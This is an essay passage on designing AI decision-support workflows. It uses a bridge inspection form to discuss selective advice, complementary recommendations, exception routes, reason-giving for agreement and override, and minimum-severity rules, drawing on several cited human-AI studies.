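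Selective advice may also be harder to refuse. When workers' first estimates differed from the algorithm's, they adopted its prediction 73.5 percent of the time with selective advice and 30.5 percent with constant advice. Some of that gap may exist because the selective advice was better chosen. But even among workers who received advice at random, those who got less of it followed it more often, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect.

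The effect may depend on who gets the advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people financial decisions and an AI adviser that either always answered or sometimes displayed "No advice available." Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, selective advice raised later acceptance from 38.2 to 53.3 percent. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73.4 to 68.1 percent, which could be chance. The adviser that always answered sometimes recommended swapping one good option for another, which may have irritated the confident participants. Still, bridge inspectors probably see themselves as experts, so an authority that advises them less often should check whether they have started accepting whatever advice it still gives.

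A missing suggestion can also influence people. An inspector who enters a 3 and sees no suggestion may take that as approval, when the tool may have had too little information to make one. The form should show which is the case.

### Advice that adds what the person lacks

McLaughlin and Spiess changed the content of the advice instead of its timing. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* describes a hiring game in which 1,083 people each made 25 decisions about fictional applicants. The players knew which job an applicant wanted, while the algorithm had access only to the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60 percent of the sales applicants and 40 percent of the communications applicants.

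A standard predictive algorithm recommended hiring every type in which at least half the applicants were good. The complementary algorithm left engineers out of its calculation because players could recognise a good engineer by the job alone. It therefore recommended against type E, which included good engineers but mostly bad applicants for the other jobs. That advice was wrong for the engineers, but a player who knew the job could override it.

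Players decided correctly 69.5 percent of the time without advice, 76.2 percent with the predictive algorithm and 81.6 percent with the complementary one. A version that made no recommendation for some types reached 78.8 percent, and one that combined both ideas reached 80.1 percent. The screen showed players exactly what the algorithm would recommend for each type, so the method didn't depend on hiding anything from them.

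The game was much more controlled than a workplace, since the designers knew exactly what information each side had. Even so, 376 of the 961 players who got recommendations failed a question about how their algorithm worked, and the results were clearer among those who passed. The equivalent for bridge inspection would be a tool that concentrates on cases the inspector can't settle on site, with a note beside each grade that the tool had photographs but no information about how the deck moved.

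### A route for reports that don't fit

Someone who can't express a judgement in the permitted form needs another way to get it acted on. An exception route lets the inspector mark a report as "grade doesn't fit", explain why and send it to an engineer. The scheduler reserves a place for the bridge in the meantime. Otherwise, marking an exception would delay the repair, giving the inspector a reason to enter a false 4 instead.

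No experiment here compares a pipeline that has such a route with one that doesn't, but a rough calculation shows when the route is worthwhile. Suppose, as before, that a needless trip costs 1 and a missed repair costs 3, and that an engineer can settle a doubtful case for 0.1 by studying the photographs and calling the inspector. If there is a 25 percent chance that the bearing is failing, sending a crew and leaving the bridge alone both have an expected cost of 0.75, so using the engineer saves 0.65. If the chance is 2 percent, leaving the bridge alone has an expected cost of only 0.06, which is less than the engineer's 0.1. The route is worthwhile when the chance is between about 3 and 90 percent.

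The option to mark an exception has to appear before the AI's suggestion. In one study in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people withheld judgement about 35 percent of the time without AI advice and 1 percent with it. An inspector who already sees a plausible suggestion of 3 on the screen may never think of marking an exception.

Agudo and colleagues suggest that a human auditor or committee should settle disagreements between a person and an AI. This helps only if the auditor has time to read each case. If inspectors send the engineer hundreds of exceptions, the engineer will start approving them at a glance, which only moves the problem from the inspectors to the engineer.

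### Making agreement cost as much as refusal

Catalonia's prison service uses RisCanvi, a system that rates inmates' risk of reoffending. According to Agudo and colleagues, an official who changes its rating needs a second person to validate the change, and officials agree with the system 96.8 percent of the time. If only changes need validating, an official in a hurry has a reason to leave the rating alone, though the agreement rate doesn't show that the extra step deters officials from changing ratings.

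Both accepting and overriding a system's advice need scrutiny, because accepting advice without examining it can be just as wrong as rejecting it carelessly. Requiring a reason only for overrides, which is usually defended as a way to scrutinise them, adds paperwork to refusal alone. If people have to give a reason either way, refusing takes no more paperwork than agreeing.

Asking for a reason every time would produce a lot of boilerplate, and random selection avoids most of it. Suppose inspectors keep the suggested grade in 82 reports out of 100 and change it in 18. Asking for a reason after every change produces 18 explanations, all from inspectors who rejected the suggestion. Asking in a random 18 percent of all reports produces the same number, about 15 of them from inspectors who agreed. The authority then learns less about overrides, which are often the most useful cases for improving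 the tool, but it finds out whether inspectors who agree can say why. Calls from the office should follow the same random rule.

Adherence targets undo these design choices, as NaviHealth's former employees described. They can also lead an organisation to choose the less helpful tool. In the hiring game, players went against the predictive algorithm in 19.7 percent of cases and against the complementary one in 25.6 percent, yet they made better decisions with the complementary one. The authority should judge both its tool and its inspectors by independent examinations of the bridges.

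### Delay, consistency and when to make a rule

The delay from these design choices looks small, though an authority might still object to it, and might also object that they bring back the inconsistency the tool was meant to remove. In Fogliato's study, radiologists took no longer when they had to answer before seeing the AI's findings. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, answering first added 57 seconds to cases that otherwise took about ten and a half minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. The increase was 92 seconds when the researchers left out six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions. At 92 seconds a bridge, an inspector with seven bridges a day would lose about eleven minutes. Exceptions and random explanations would add to that.

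The loss of consistency is more serious. A common scale, clear definitions and practice on the same photographs can preserve much of the benefit of standardisation. But two similar bridges would still get the same treatment more often if everyone accepted the tool's grade than if inspectors decided for themselves. Drivers on the bridge with the stricter inspector gain from the difference, and drivers on the other one lose.

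Where that matters most, the authority should make a rule and present it as a rule. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if people always comply and have no information of their own, the best recommendation is simply the best decision the algorithm could make on its own. The person then only signs off on it. Calling it a rule is also more honest when managers would punish refusal anyway. Inspectors, drivers and courts can read a published rule and challenge it, and if it turns out badly, the authority that wrote it is responsible.

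People who write a rule can't foresee every case, but letting the rule set only a minimum partly solves this. A rule that any crack above a certain width gets at least a 4 makes ratings of the worst cases consistent, and an inspector who has noticed something else can still go higher. This suits bridges, where missing a failure is worse than a wasted trip. It would suit bail decisions less well, because a minimum level of severity would keep some people in jail needlessly.

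### The bridge form, redesigned

With these changes, an inspection would go as follows:

1. The form shows the definitions of the five grades, the last report and its photographs. The grade field is empty.
2. The inspector enters a provisional grade and the observation that mattered most, or marks the report as an exception.
3. The tool computes its own grade without seeing the inspector's. It shows that grade only where independent examinations of similar bridges suggest it will help, and states what it is based on. In a random share of those cases, it holds the advice back so that the authority can keep measuring its effect.
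4. The inspector keeps or changes the provisional grade with the same number of clicks.
5. The scheduler acts on the signed grade. An engineer reads the exceptions, any report that fell below a 4 after the suggestion appeared, and a random sample of the rest.

The inspector who felt the deck jolt would enter a 4 and write "deck jolted under lorry" before the tool suggested a rating. The tool might then suggest a 3, with a note that this was based only on photographs. The inspector could still accept the 3, particularly at the end of a long day, but the change from 4 to 3 would send the report to an engineer that week. If several inspectors reported jolts and crews kept finding failing bearings, the authority could add a field for movement under traffic, and perhaps a rule that any jolt gets at least a 4.
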